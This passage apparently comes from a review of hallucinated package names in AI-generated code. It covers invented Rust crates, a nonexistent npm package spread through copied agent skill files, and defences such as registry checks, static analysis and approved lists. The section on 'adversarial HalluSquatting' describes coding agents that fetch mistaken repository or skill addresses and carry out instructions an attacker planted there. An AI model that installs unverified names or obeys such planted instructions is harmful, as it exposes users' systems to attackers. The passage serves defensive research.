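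Models also invent names for Rust packages, which are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, collected 48,494 crate references from code by six models and found no match for 22.23% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate (16.18%) and Claude 4 Opus the highest (26.90%). Neither model size nor temperature had a significant effect on the rate.

Zheng and colleagues attribute about 45% of the unmatched references to real modules that the code treated as separate crates, mostly from Rust's standard library. This may overstate the errors, because their extraction rules treat the name before a double colon as a crate. The rules could therefore flag `thread::spawn`, which is valid once a program has imported `std::thread`. Five of the ten most frequent "crates", including `thashset` and `tu32`, look like real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which suggests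 a fault in the extraction.

The 22% figure also overstates the security risk, because naming a crate in Rust source code doesn't download it. A developer or agent must first add the crate to the project's list of dependencies.

Zheng and colleagues tested two remedies on three open models. Self-refinement lowered the rate by 2.2 to 3.3 points. Retrieval lowered it by 1.9 and 1.0 points for two models and raised it slightly for the third.

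Djire and colleagues found that retrieval helped much more, cutting the average Rust rate by 24.9 points. Their models could copy names from the prompt because they only had to list packages, whereas the models in the other study had to write code. But retrieval also raised the JavaScript rate by an average of 12.7 points, so it needs to be tested for each language. Rates rose by up to 45 points when prompts contained made-up package names, much as models accepted the fictional packages in the tests of impossible requests.

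### A package that spread before it existed

Invented names can also spread by copying. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes a case that the security company Aikido found on npm. Commands to run a package called `react-codeshift` appeared in 237 GitHub repositories, although nobody had published a package with that name. The name seems to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

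Eriksen traced it to an October 2025 change that added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for an AI agent) to one project. Other users copied the project, and one translated the file into Japanese, apparently without checking that the package existed.

On January 14, 2026, Eriksen claimed the name with an empty package so nobody could use it for an attack. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners fetch new packages. Downloads of an unused package usually stop after that, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the copied instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded the package.

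### Agents that fetch what they name

A coding agent can fetch what it has named without waiting for the user. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, using code repositories and skills instead of packages. A user often gives only a project's name, so the agent has to work out the full address. Agents and the models behind them got the address wrong in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and up to 100% of requests to install a skill. If a stranger controls the wrong address, the agent may read and follow instructions the stranger put there. Spira and colleagues call this "adversarial HalluSquatting".

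The researchers tested nine applications, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. The coding tools carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts, and the general assistants in 40% to 100%. They published only harmless material and informed the affected companies beforehand.

These rates show that the attack can work, but not how often ordinary requests go wrong. Each test had only 10 or 20 attempts, and the error rate depended on the project, its age and the model. Letting the model search for the project first reduced the errors substantially. Spira and colleagues therefore recommend that applications require a search before any download, though a search can still return the wrong item.

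### What automatic checks miss

The simplest defence is to look up each package in the registry before installing it. This only catches names that nobody has registered, which would fail to install anyway. The lookup still succeeds if a stranger has registered the invented name, or if the name belongs to a real package that does something else.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detection tool that flagged 179 of the 823 package names that local coding models produced. About half of the 179 did not exist on PyPI. The rest did, so a lookup would have accepted them, but their descriptions or other metadata looked suspicious. Many of these scored only slightly above 0.5 on the tool's scale from 0 to 1, so a flag is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove malice. Some were harmless confusions, such as `skimage`, the import name of a package that users install as `scikit-image`.

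When an attacker registers an invented name, methods that rely on the registry can also misclassify it. *LLM Ghostbusters* uses the registry to decide which names are invented, so it would treat the attacker's package as valid.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find invented packages, functions and parameters. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested it on Python code from six models. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 8.1% to 40% of responses used library features that don't exist. The tools detected 14% to 85% of these.

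The researchers examined 600 cases by hand to estimate the most that static analysis could catch. They put the limit at 77% of the cases in one set of tasks, 70.5% in another and 48.5% in the third. The 85% exceeds all three limits because tools sometimes flagged a faulty program for the wrong reason. In the set with the 77% limit, existing tools flagged 56.7% of the cases but identified the real fault in only 37.6%.

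Some of the remaining errors depend on the data a program receives when it runs. Others came from vague requests or faulty tests, so they may not have been hallucinations.

Detecting a fault didn't reliably lead to a correct program. Repair made more programs run, but the remaining failures often included invented features. Constrained decoding with a grammar built from library documentation had mixed results and sometimes lowered accuracy.

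Static analysis has the same security weakness as a registry lookup. Once a developer has installed a stranger's package, the import works, so the tool may find nothing wrong.

### Approved lists and human review

Restricting a model to a list of permitted packages gives a firmer guarantee against invented names. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, turn such a list into a mask that applies only while the model writes package names in an install command. Their list held 706,618 names from PyPI, and they tested five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The mask reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from 3.25–8.39% to zero, but responses took 7% to 28% longer.

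The guarantee depends on what the list contains. A fixed copy of PyPI blocks names that strangers claim later, but it includes any malicious package already there. A shorter list of packages that engineers have vetted offers more protection, but someone has to maintain it, and it blocks useful packages until they are added. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists blunt and reactive for this reason. The mask can also force the model to make a wrong but permitted choice, as MARIN's can. Checking the finished command against the list avoids this, because the developer can see which name the model originally chose.

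Registries can help by blocking or reserving likely names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the shared list, its security team reported that existing rules left only 41 of the Python names open to registration.

Human review is weak if it consists only of approving an installation. The tool that runs npm packages asks for confirmation before downloading one, but Eriksen says most people and agents simply agree. Spira and colleagues doubt that people can keep checking agents' actions as the agents become more autonomous. Eriksen recommends reviewing skill files as carefully as code and confirming that each package exists and comes from the expected publisher. An approved list makes this more practical because reviewers only have to examine packages not yet on it.
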